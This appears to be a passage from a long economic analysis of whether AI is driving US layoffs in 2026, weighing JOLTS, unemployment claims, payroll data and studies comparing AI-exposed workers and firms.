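The most direct official measure is layoffs and discharges, which the Labor Department's Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates every month in its JOLTS survey. The survey uses a random sample of about 21,000 workplaces, according to the BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Layoffs and discharges cover everyone whose employer ended their job, including people fired for misconduct and seasonal workers let go when the season ends. People who quit or retire are in other categories. For the invented insurer that announced 400 cuts, this measure would include the 200 people it laid off, but not the 90 who left on their own or the 60 posts that were already vacant.

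| Measure | Latest figure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs and discharges | 1.567 million in October 2026 | Jobs that employers leave empty |
| New unemployment claims | 181,000 in the week to November 28 | People who don't qualify or don't apply |
| Payroll employment | Down 6,000 in November | Losses that new jobs elsewhere offset |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% in November | People who have stopped looking for work |
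| Job openings | 7.739 million in October | Whether employers fill them |

Layoffs were low in the autumn of 2026. October layoffs, reported by Carter (2026) in *Job Market*, were 324,000 lower than a year earlier, according to webindia123's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). Employers laid off or discharged about 1% of all employees that month, a rate that Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, described as near historic lows.

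Unemployment claims come out weekly, so they give the earliest warning of a wave of layoffs. New claims fell to 181,000 in late November, the lowest level since 1969 (ABC News, *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969*, 2026). Thomas Simons, an economist at the investment bank Jefferies, cautioned that seasonal adjustments around Thanksgiving may have affected that number (EconoTimes, *U.S. Jobless Claims Fall to 181,000, Lowest Since May 1969*, 2026). The more reliable four-week average was also low, at 194,000. It had mostly stayed between 200,000 and 240,000 since the start of 2022 (Brown, *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low*, 2026).

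People file 194,000 unemployment claims a week, or about 840,000 a month, which is a little more than half the number of people employers lay off or discharge. Some of the others don't qualify for benefits, and some find a new job before they apply.

Payroll employment, the number of jobs on employers' books, fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The BLS also cut its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs. It first reported a gain of 29,000 for September, raised it to 60,000, and then cut it to 3,000. It lowered October's gain from 165,000 to 144,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

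Payroll employment grew modestly over the whole year. Before these revisions, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had reported an increase of 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026. Subtracting the 78,000 leaves about 807,000, or 67,000 a month.

The unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of households. It fell from 4.1% to 4.0% in November even though payrolls shrank, because the labor force (people who have a job or are looking for one) lost 178,000 people, according to Inquisitr's *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). AP's *US employers unexpectedly cut 23,000 jobs amid strain from the Iran war* (2026) reported that unemployment also dipped in July as Americans left the job market.

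A laid-off worker who stops looking for work is no longer counted as unemployed. In August, 5.7 million people outside the labor force wanted a job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). That number had changed little over the month, which doesn't suggest that many workers had suddenly given up looking. But it is not much smaller than the 6.9 million people the agency counted as unemployed in November.

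These five measures can show changes in jobs, but none records whether AI was the reason, so analysts have to work out the cause.

### About 1% of layoffs

Employers attributed 112,713 job cuts to AI from January through July, an average of about 16,100 a month. That average is equal to about 1% of a month's layoffs and discharges, whether compared with July's total of 1,666,000 (0.97%) or October's lower total of 1,567,000 (1.03%).

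| Month in 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | Layoffs and discharges | AI cuts as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 21,490 | 1,667,000 | 1.3% |
| May | 38,579 | 1,761,000 | 2.2% |
| June | 14,029 | 1,785,000 | 0.8% |
| July | 10,970 | 1,666,000 | 0.7% |
| October | 1,265 | 1,567,000 | 0.1% |

These percentages compare two numbers. They don't measure the share of layoffs that AI caused, because an announced cut may not lead to a layoff, and the reason an employer gives may not be the actual cause.

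Through July, employers announced an average of about 68,100 job cuts a month for all reasons, equal to 4% of layoffs and discharges. They attributed 24% of those cuts to AI, which is equal to about 1% of layoffs and discharges. That can be consistent with Gallup's survey, in which 1% of laid-off workers named AI.

AI-attributed cuts are a small part of American layoffs. Even if AI caused all of them, plus twice as many that Challenger missed, the total would be only about 3% of layoffs.

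But an effect of 16,100 jobs a month, the average number of cuts attributed to AI, could be real and still not be visible in the national totals. When the BLS revised its June estimate of layoffs, it added 19,000, more than that average. Layoffs then fell by 119,000 from June to July, about seven times the average. The September payroll revision was 57,000 jobs.

Job losses of this size are too small to show up clearly in the national layoff or unemployment rate. If AI had caused 16,000 of July's 1,666,000 layoffs, the published layoff rate would have been 1.0% with or without them. If all 112,713 job cuts attributed to AI had happened at once and none of the workers had found another job, the unemployment rate would have risen by less than 0.07 percentage points, and the BLS rounds it to the nearest 0.1.

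National totals can still rule out much larger effects. If AI were causing an extra 500,000 layoffs a month, the layoff rate would rise from 1.0% to about 1.3%, and unemployment claims would probably climb too. No such increase has occurred. Only an equally large fall in layoffs made for other reasons could hide it, which is hard to believe when layoffs were already low.

An effect of AI should be easier to see in single industries than in national totals, because AI-attributed cuts are not spread evenly. From April through July, employers in the information industry laid off or discharged 193,000 people. In the same four months, employers in all industries attributed 85,068 announced cuts to AI, equal to 44% of the information industry's layoffs and discharges, and technology companies probably announced most of them. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the official information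 industry includes film studios and telephone companies but leaves out many technology firms. Still, an effect that is tiny in the national total could be large for software workers.

Layoffs in the information industry rose by 25,000 in October, webindia123 reported, although employers attributed fewer cuts to AI that month than in any other month of the year. Companies may have been carrying out plans they had announced in the spring. The increase could also have been unrelated to AI, or come partly from sampling error in a small industry.

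### How few layoffs can go with weak hiring

Employment depends on hiring as much as on layoffs. In July 2026, employers hired 5,054,000 people, while 5,072,000 quit, retired, lost their jobs or left for other reasons, so employment shrank by 18,000. Employers laid off 106,000 fewer people than in July 2025, but the main change was in hiring, which fell by 171,000.

In finance and insurance, for example, employers laid off 14,000 people in July 2026, down from 37,000 a year earlier, but their hiring also fell, from 151,000 to 92,000. Existing employees were less likely to lose their jobs, but graduates had a much harder time getting hired. Figures for one industry in one month are rough, and banks may have hired less because AI handles more of the paperwork or because high interest rates reduced the number of mortgages.

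Employers can often shrink their workforce by not replacing people who quit. About 3.3 million Americans quit their jobs in October. If employers had chosen not to replace 3% of them, they would have eliminated about 100,000 jobs in a month, six times the monthly average of AI-attributed cuts, without layoffs, unemployment claims or announcements. Payroll growth would have been lower, but the payroll data would not have shown why.

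Low layoffs are therefore strong evidence that AI isn't pushing large numbers of people out of their jobs, but weak evidence about whether it is keeping others from being hired, because layoff figures don't include people looking for their first job. These people usually can't claim unemployment benefits either, and the unemployment rate includes them only while they keep looking.

### Job postings as a test of Magrini's statement

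The kind of data that Lightcast sells often comes from online job advertisements, which could help show whether AI caused the layoffs. Advertisements appear quickly and usually describe the occupation and skills, so an analyst can check whether employers still want translators or junior programmers. JOLTS reports its figures by industry, so an analyst can't use them to separate a bank's programmers from its cashiers.

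Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of hiring. An employer may post one advertisement for 20 warehouse jobs, leave it online after filling them, or hire through personal contacts and post nothing. A database that collects advertisements from many websites also has to identify duplicates. And advertisements don't record layoffs, so they can't show how many of the 112,713 planned job cuts involved replacing workers with software.

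The official count of job openings is stricter and includes a position only if the job exists, work could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. By that definition, openings in October were the highest since May 2024. Irwin pointed out that much of the increase came from white-collar fields that seem especially vulnerable to AI. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services.

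This fits Magrini's statement, since employers that were replacing large numbers of office workers would be unlikely to look for more of them. But one month of data is weak evidence, and finance and insurance had only 285,000 openings in July, so a jump of 162,000 may be partly noise. Employers also hired 104,000 fewer people in October than in September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026), so the extra openings had not yet become jobs.

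Job openings in the information industry fell from 157,000 in July 2025 to 96,000 in July 2026, a drop of 39%, while openings across the economy rose by 3%. AI could be a cause, but so could earlier overhiring or companies' need to save money for data centers.

Magrini was right that AI wasn't replacing workers "en masse", at least through layoffs, which fell further after she said it. The weak payroll report for November doesn't contradict her, because hiring was flat in every major industry, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). If AI had caused the stall, hiring should have slowed much more in office work than in restaurants and construction.

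### Goldman Sachs's 208,000 layoffs and 319,000 construction jobs

AI also creates jobs, most visibly for the people who build data centers. In the December 1, 2026 edition of Goldman Sachs's regular report on AI adoption, the bank's economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. They also estimated that employment in the kinds of construction involved in data centers had risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the broader trend in construction (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

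Lichtenberg warned that the two numbers aren't comparable, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that AI has added 111,000 jobs. The numbers have different starting dates, and that isn't the only problem.

The 208,000 is a running total of announced cuts over 42 months, or about 5,000 a month, and many of the people laid off in 2023 will have found other jobs by now. The 319,000 is an estimate of how many more construction jobs exist today than the trend would predict, so comparing it directly with the cumulative total of cuts would be a mistake.

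Neither the 208,000 nor Challenger's slightly lower total of 193,226 from 2023 through October 2026 includes hiring freezes or attrition. Goldman modeled the net effect on employment and estimated that, as of June 2026, industries affected by AI were losing about 11,000 jobs a month. That is more than double the monthly average of its layoff count, though the two cover different periods.

The construction estimate depends on what would have happened without data centers. Some of the electricians would probably have wired offices or apartment buildings instead, in which case AI moved their jobs rather than creating them. Most of the work ends when the building is finished, and the boom could stop if companies cut their spending on AI.

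The two numbers would cover different people even if both were exact. A customer service agent who loses a job in Phoenix can't easily become an electrician in Louisiana.

Lichtenberg argued that AI's biggest measurable effect on hiring so far has come from building its hardware. Construction workers appear on payrolls, but there is no record of the jobs that employers would have advertised without AI. The comparison is good evidence that AI spending supports many jobs, but not that it supports more jobs than AI has displaced.

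The construction boom also makes national totals harder to interpret. In November, when total payrolls fell, specialty contractors for nonresidential buildings added 8,800 jobs. If AI was reducing office hiring by about as much, the construction gains would have hidden its effect in the total.

### Energy costs, the Iran war, interest rates and tariffs

American employers had several reasons besides AI to cut jobs in 2026. The war with Iran raised energy prices, interest rates were high, and many companies faced tariffs. The economy still grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July through September, helped by investment in AI, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026).

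If one of these pressures were driving layoffs, the industries most sensitive to it should have laid off more people than before. Expensive fuel hurts transportation companies, tariffs hurt manufacturers and shops that depend on imports, and high interest rates discourage construction. The table compares seasonally adjusted BLS figures for July 2025 with the average for April through July 2026.

| Industry | Layoffs and discharges, July 2025 | Monthly average, April–July 2026 |
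|---|---|---|
| Construction | 200,000 | 154,000 |
| Manufacturing | 113,000 | 94,000 |
| Retail | 173,000 | 138,000 |
| Transportation, warehousing and utilities | 121,000 | 118,000 |
| Hotels and restaurants | 113,000 | 188,000 |
| Professional and business services | 423,000 | 460,000 |
| Information | 39,000 | 48,000 |
| All industries | 1,772,000 | 1,720,000 |

Layoffs fell in construction, manufacturing and retail, and barely changed in transportation. That counts against the idea that tariffs, fuel prices or interest rates caused a new round of layoffs in 2026. They could still have led to some job losses. Construction might have had more layoffs without the data center boom, and retailers were recovering from an unusually bad year.

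Hotels and restaurants had the largest increase. AI is an unlikely cause, since it can't clean rooms or serve meals. The war is a more plausible one, because households that pay more for gasoline may eat out and travel less. However, the baseline is a single month, July 2025, which may have been unusually good for the industry. Restaurants were also adding jobs in August.

The increases in information and in professional and business services are what one would expect if AI were displacing office workers. They total about 46,000 a month, which would be a large effect if AI caused all of it. But these industries have many other reasons for layoffs, including overhiring during the pandemic, and a single month is a weak baseline for them too.

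A general slump can't explain why employers began naming AI so much more often in 2026, because the job market was improving. ABC News reported that employers added only 9,700 jobs a month in 2025, when high interest rates and uncertainty over trade policy held back hiring. In 2026 they added about 70,000 a month through November, after the latest revisions. Meanwhile, AI-attributed cuts more than tripled from their 2025 monthly average.

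Interest rates and energy prices work better as explanations for weak hiring. An employer unsure about next year's costs can postpone hiring more easily than it can dismiss people and replace them later. CBS News linked November's job losses to high interest rates and inflation. The causes also overlap, since a war that raises fuel prices adds to inflation, which gives the central bank a reason to keep interest rates high.

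Employers increasingly cited the economy as a reason for job cuts. Lichtenberg reported that by the end of October, they had attributed 130,531 of the year's announced cuts to market and economic conditions and 121,401 to AI. From August through October, they attributed about 40,500 cuts to the economy and fewer than 8,700 to AI. The count for the economy has the same weakness as the count for AI, because both rely on employers' stated reasons.

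A technology company's layoffs can have both economic and AI-related causes. Fuel prices and tariffs matter little to a software firm, but high interest rates make it more expensive to borrow for data centers, which gives the firm more reason to fund them by cutting payroll. It might have kept the staff if rates had been lower, but it was building the data centers because of AI. National data can't separate the two causes. Doing so requires comparing workers or firms that face the same interest rates and energy prices but differ in how much of their work AI can do.

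## Studies comparing workers and firms more and less exposed to AI

To estimate AI's effect, economists compare workers in occupations where AI could do much of the work with other workers, before and after AI spread. They also compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't. These comparisons measure AI's effect only if both groups would have changed in the same way without it.

### A worked comparison

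Suppose some companies employ 1,000 young people in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, and another 1,000 in less exposed jobs, such as caring for patients and wiring buildings. Three years later, they have 900 people in the exposed jobs and 1,050 in the others. If the exposed jobs would also have grown by 5% without AI, the companies would now have 1,050 people in them, so the actual number is 150, or 14%, lower than it would have been. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one group's change from the other's.

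Suppose 400 of the exposed jobs were at technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic. The total could then have fallen to 900 in very different ways.

| Young workers | Before | After, if only technology hiring slumped | After, if AI reduced hiring in all exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs, technology companies | 400 | 270 | 360 |
| Exposed jobs, other companies | 600 | 630 | 540 |
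| All exposed jobs | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Less exposed jobs | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,050 |

If AI had no effect and hiring slumped only at technology companies, exposed jobs at other companies would grow by 5%, the same as less exposed jobs. A researcher using the simple comparison would still attribute 150 missing jobs to AI, but could catch the mistake by leaving out technology companies, because the gap would then disappear. If AI was the cause, the gap outside technology would still be 14%, with 540 exposed jobs instead of the expected 630. This check doesn't help if something else, such as high interest rates, reduced office hiring in every industry.

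The comparison can also overstate job losses when AI pushes people into less exposed jobs. Suppose neither kind of job would have grown without AI, and the 50 extra people in less exposed jobs are graduates who became electricians because they couldn't find work as programmers. AI then eliminated 100 exposed jobs, not the 150 that the comparison suggests, and half of the people affected found other work.

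### How economists measure exposure

An AI exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much people already use it for that work. Most of these studies use scores from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated tasks in O*NET, a US database covering about 800 occupations. They judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could in theory make each task at least twice as fast (Anthropic, *Labor market impacts of AI*, 2026). Economists combine the task ratings into a score for each occupation, then usually sort occupations into five groups from least to most exposed.

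These theoretical ratings match actual use fairly well. Anthropic found that tasks rated as fully feasible for a language model alone accounted for 68% of the use of its model Claude, and tasks rated as not feasible accounted for 3%. But Claude's users aren't typical of all workers. A high score also doesn't mean that AI will replace anyone, since a company whose programmers work faster with AI can build more software instead of cutting jobs.

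### Young workers in ADP's payroll records

The best-known American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which the Stanford economists first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP through June 2026. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 and includes between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees a month.

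From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, they would employ 110 young workers for every 100 they employed at the start, rather than 89. That is a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Nearly half of the shortfall comes from growth in less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs.

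Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment at the firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%, so the records show no widespread job losses.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 18 percentage points for young workers when they compared only the most and least exposed groups, in a sample of firms that goes back to 2018. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 25 points. This interval accounts for statistical noise, but not for the possibility that something other than AI caused the gap.

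Leaving out computer occupations hardly changed the estimate, and leaving out technology firms reduced it only slightly, so a slump in technology hiring does not explain the result.

The timing of the decline is a harder problem for studies that attribute it to AI. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the first rate rise but before ChatGPT's launch. Frank, Sabet, Simon and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from unemployment records and online career histories in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, and warned against treating the launch as a clean natural experiment. According to The Wealth Advisor, New York Fed researchers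 also found that employers' demand for exposed occupations had weakened before the launch, and that the gap between more and less exposed occupations did not widen noticeably faster afterward.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, their estimate changed only from 17.9 points to 17.8. But the measure of sensitivity is based on the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of high rates on software or consulting firms.

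Their better reply is that the decline went further than a return to normal would explain. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and that gain was gone by late 2022. The relative decline then continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates were falling, and took the most exposed occupations about 17 points below their pre-pandemic position.

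SIEPR notes that in an earlier version of the Stanford study, after controlling for other causes, the researchers found no notable decline among entry-level workers until 2024. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline that began in 2024 than of an earlier one, because by then models were better and more companies used them.

#### Education and remote work

The estimated gap shrinks most when the researchers adjust for education. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates cuts it from 18 points to 9, with a standard error of about 5, so it is no longer clearly different from zero. In the sample that starts in 2021, the gap falls from 19 points to 6, with a standard error of 7.5.

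One explanation is that the pandemic disrupted the education of recent graduates, who then had trouble getting jobs that require a degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be part of how AI affects work, since AI is good at the written-down knowledge people learn in college. Adjusting for education would then remove some of AI's real effect. They therefore treat the larger and smaller estimates as the ends of a range.

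Both arguments are reasonable, and it is hard to decide between them with the available data. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% college graduates, so there are few graduate jobs with low exposure to compare with the exposed ones. But problems specific to graduates can't explain why young workers in exposed jobs also fell behind in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees.

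Remote work is another possible cause, because new employees learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home. Lambert and Schindler, who used online career profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and employment. In the ADP records, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the difference between the datasets may explain the disagreement.

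They also used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them from those where it mostly helps people do the tasks themselves. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in use for automation (standard error 1.8). Use that helps workers do their tasks had no clear effect on employment in this age group. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern, so it is some of the best evidence that AI played a part. But the tasks people hand over to Claude may also be routine ones that companies were already sending abroad, so offshoring could also explain the pattern.

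#### How far the 19% applies

The sample of ADP clients overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations compared with American employers overall. It also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period, although including them gives similar results.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 points in the survey, with a 95% confidence interval from a gap of 5.5 points to a lead of 1.1 points for the most exposed. The two sources gave similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differed most for education, health and public administration, where the survey showed exposed young workers pulling ahead.

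In 2024, the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey, which could explain some of the difference. Without weighting, the survey's gap rises to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 19% to all young Americans. The evidence is much stronger for offices than for hospitals and schools.

Broader measures show even less sign of an effect from AI. SIEPR calculated that unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022, slightly less than the 0.85 points among the least exposed. This is consistent with the ADP results because official figures group unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, so graduates who have never had a job aren't counted in either group. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

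The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, tracks changes in the mix of occupations. SIEPR cites the lab's October 2025 report as evidence that employment in highly exposed occupations was fairly stable. This measure would show a collapse in programming jobs, but it can miss changes within an occupation. If companies hire 100 fewer junior programmers and 100 more senior ones, the share of programmers stays the same.

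### Firms that adopt AI and firms that don't

Exposure scores only describe what AI could do in an occupation. If AI is reducing employment, job losses should be larger at firms that use it than at firms that don't. Several research teams have looked for this difference.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, updated May 2026) uses LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements from about 281,000 US firms, covering 2015 to March 2025. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 10,433 firms (3.7%) did so, but they accounted for about 16% of the jobs.

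Junior employment followed the same trend at AI adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters, and within six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had no similar break in trend. The junior decline was 8% after eight quarters under a second method, which followed each adopter from the date of its first advertisement.

The main objection is that adopters differ from other firms. On average they have five times as many employees, and 24% are in the information industry, compared with 6% of other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger reply that the decline remains when they compare junior and senior workers at the same firm and allow for different trends in each industry. They also found no sign that junior jobs at adopters were more sensitive to interest rates.

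Those checks rule out causes that affect a whole firm equally, but not causes that affect only its junior staff, as remote work could. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later, so junior hiring at those firms might have fallen even without AI.

The timing is also odd, because the decline began in early 2023, when few companies can have had AI doing much of their work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped filling jobs they expected AI to take over, but their data can't test this. If managers expected too much of AI, the decline may be temporary.

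After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became rarer in advertisements for junior jobs at firms that adopted AI, but not in their advertisements for senior jobs. The drop was about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, with a standard error of about 2, so it is only borderline significant.

#### The opposite result in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found almost no effect. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including programming, accounting and customer support, and linked the answers to government records through December 2024. They compared workers who used chatbots with those who didn't, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't.

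The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the confidence intervals rule out effects larger than 2%. Young workers in exposed occupations lost ground in Denmark, as they did in the United States. But they lost no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, which seriously weakens the case that AI caused the decline.

Studies that compare firms that adopted AI with other firms may miss some of its effect on jobs. About 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had still used one at work, so the comparison group was also partly exposed to AI. An employer could also stop hiring because it expects to use AI, before it has adopted any. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list anticipation and poor measurement among the weaknesses of such studies.

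The Danish and American studies also measure different kinds of adoption. Encouraging accountants to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than recruiting someone to rebuild the accounts department around AI, so it is plausible that only the larger step reduced junior hiring. Among Danish chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, which helps explain why their employers didn't need fewer workers.

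The Danish results also concern the chatbots of 2024. Companies now use much more capable models, and many more companies use AI. The US Census Bureau's estimate of the share of businesses using AI rose from 5% in February 2024 to 18% in December 2025, although some of the increase came from a change in the survey question in November 2025.

#### Adopters that grow

A newer study, by economists working with the expense management company Ramp, covered nearly 22,000 US companies from January 2021 to February 2026, according to WICPA's *Research suggests jobs may be safer at companies that embrace AI* (2026). It found that companies that spent more on AI increased their workforces by an average of 10% in the two years after adopting it, and that the biggest spenders increased entry-level hiring by 12%.

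Many of these companies were growing quickly with venture capital. A start-up that has just raised $50 million may buy AI tools and hire 30 people in the same month without the tools causing the hiring. The result is good evidence that companies can adopt AI and keep hiring, but weak evidence that AI creates jobs at ordinary employers.

Lisa Simon, who co-wrote the study and is chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, still thinks AI is "enabling a lot of the hiring decline that we're seeing" (*Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?*, The Irish Times, 2026). Her view is compatible with the study's findings if companies that grow with AI are a small part of the economy.

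In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) combined Lightcast's data on job advertisements with a Census Bureau survey of AI use. They found no evidence that firms or industries with more AI adoption had reduced their job advertisements. They also concluded that AI had not contributed "even modestly" to the national slowdown in job advertisements.

Liu and Webber's note is the closest published support for Magrini's statement that AI isn't replacing workers en masse, since it uses Lightcast's data. But they looked at the total number of job advertisements, not at particular occupations, and cautioned that some workers could still be affected. If a firm replaced 20 advertisements for junior analysts with 20 for experienced ones, the total wouldn't change. The note first appeared in March 2026, so it doesn't cover the months with the most AI-attributed cuts.

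### What executives report about their own firms

Researchers can also ask executives directly about AI's effects. This needs no comparison group, but the executives have to guess what would have happened without AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) presents the four-country survey in which more than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment so far. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026 and asked about the previous three years.

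Central banks helped recruit the executives and verify their identities in three of the four countries surveyed (the United States, Britain and Germany), so the sample is better than those in most consultants' surveys. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. American employees who answered the same question expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

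The average combines very different forecasts. In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, about 60% of executives expected AI to have no effect on jobs over the next three years, 15% expected a loss of less than 5%, and around 5% expected a larger one. The forecast leaves out companies that don't exist yet, some of which may hire people because of AI.

US surveys that used other methods also found that AI has had little effect on employment so far. SIEPR reports that only 5% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey said AI had affected their employment, and that as many of those firms had gained workers as had lost them.

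These answers are consistent with Challenger's total of 112,713, because a few very large employers can announce that many cuts while more than nine in ten firms notice no effect. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues also ended in January 2026, before the surge in AI-attributed cuts that spring.

### Less hiring, with little sign of more layoffs

Three of the studies separate departures from hiring, which matters because most people take "AI job cuts" to mean layoffs rather than reduced hiring.

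| Study | Data end | Departures | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | Fell among young workers, at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed | Fell more for young workers in exposed jobs |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | March 2025 | Fell among junior workers at adopters, relative to other firms | Fell much more than departures among junior workers at adopters |
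| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | No difference in who left | No difference in whom workplaces hired |

Both American studies therefore attribute the decline to weaker hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that a Census Bureau study by Lee Tucker also found fewer young people entering exposed industries. That study uses government records, which cover employers in general, not just ADP's clients or people with LinkedIn profiles.

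The figures on departures include people who quit, so a rise in layoffs may not show up in them. Fewer people quit when jobs are hard to find, and this can reduce total departures even if layoffs rise. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 workers quit each month and employers lay off 10. If the number who quit falls to 12 and layoffs rise to 14, departures fall from 30 to 26 even though layoffs have risen by 40%.

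Unemployment claims are a better guide to layoffs. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a 2026 study of California claims by Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence that college-educated workers in exposed occupations were more likely to lose their jobs. California has an unusually large technology industry, so the result may not apply elsewhere. It is still the most direct evidence among these studies that AI could be leading to layoffs as well as fewer openings.

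Pay has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed jobs, for both young and older workers. Among people who stayed at the same firm, those in exposed jobs got slightly smaller raises. The records exclude bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed occupations, so any cuts to these would not appear in the data.

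### From junior hiring to announced layoffs

A fall in junior hiring supports the view that AI is affecting jobs, but it doesn't show that AI caused the announced cuts, most of which concern people who already had jobs or posts that already existed. For example, the Stanford estimate reflects a bank's decision not to hire a graduate, but Challenger's count doesn't. Challenger does count an experienced programmer whom Block laid off, even though the Stanford researchers found no gap in that programmer's age group.

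AI-attributed job cuts accelerated after July 2025, but the shortfall in young workers' employment did not. Challenger counted about 27,000 AI-attributed cuts from 2023 through July 2025, or fewer than 900 a month, and about 146,000 over the next 11 months, or more than 13,000 a month. The employment shortfall grew to 15% in the earlier period and by another 4 points in the later one. If the same cause were driving both trends, they would probably have sped up together. Employers may have begun laying off experienced staff because of AI, or they may have become more willing to cite it.

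Hosseini and Lichtinger's data end in March 2025, before most of the announcements. By then Challenger had counted only about 17,000 cuts attributed to AI, less than a tenth of its cumulative total by July 2026. AI may therefore have reduced junior hiring for two years while employers rarely cited it as a reason for job cuts.

The lack of a gap among experienced workers also doesn't show that the announced cuts were unrelated to AI. Spread over 20 million workers in exposed jobs, 112,713 cuts would be less than 0.6% of the total. The Stanford study's standard error for the most exposed workers aged 35 to 40 is 3.1 percentage points, too large to detect a loss of that size even if AI had caused every cut.

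None of these studies starts with the companies that announced the cuts, as a test of the announcements would need to. ADP removes its clients' names before researchers see the records, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't pick out Block or Visa. Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn profiles, which do name employers, but they left the roughly 800 largest firms out of their main sample to keep them from distorting the results. Those firms probably include many of the companies that announced the biggest cuts. The main results hold when the firms are included.

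With newer data, researchers could match each company that blamed AI for a layoff with a similar company that made an equally large cut but gave another reason, then follow both for two years. If AI had taken over the work, the companies that blamed it should keep producing as much with fewer people in jobs exposed to AI, and should rehire less often than the others. If the two groups looked the same, employers' stated reasons would be weak evidence of what AI had done.
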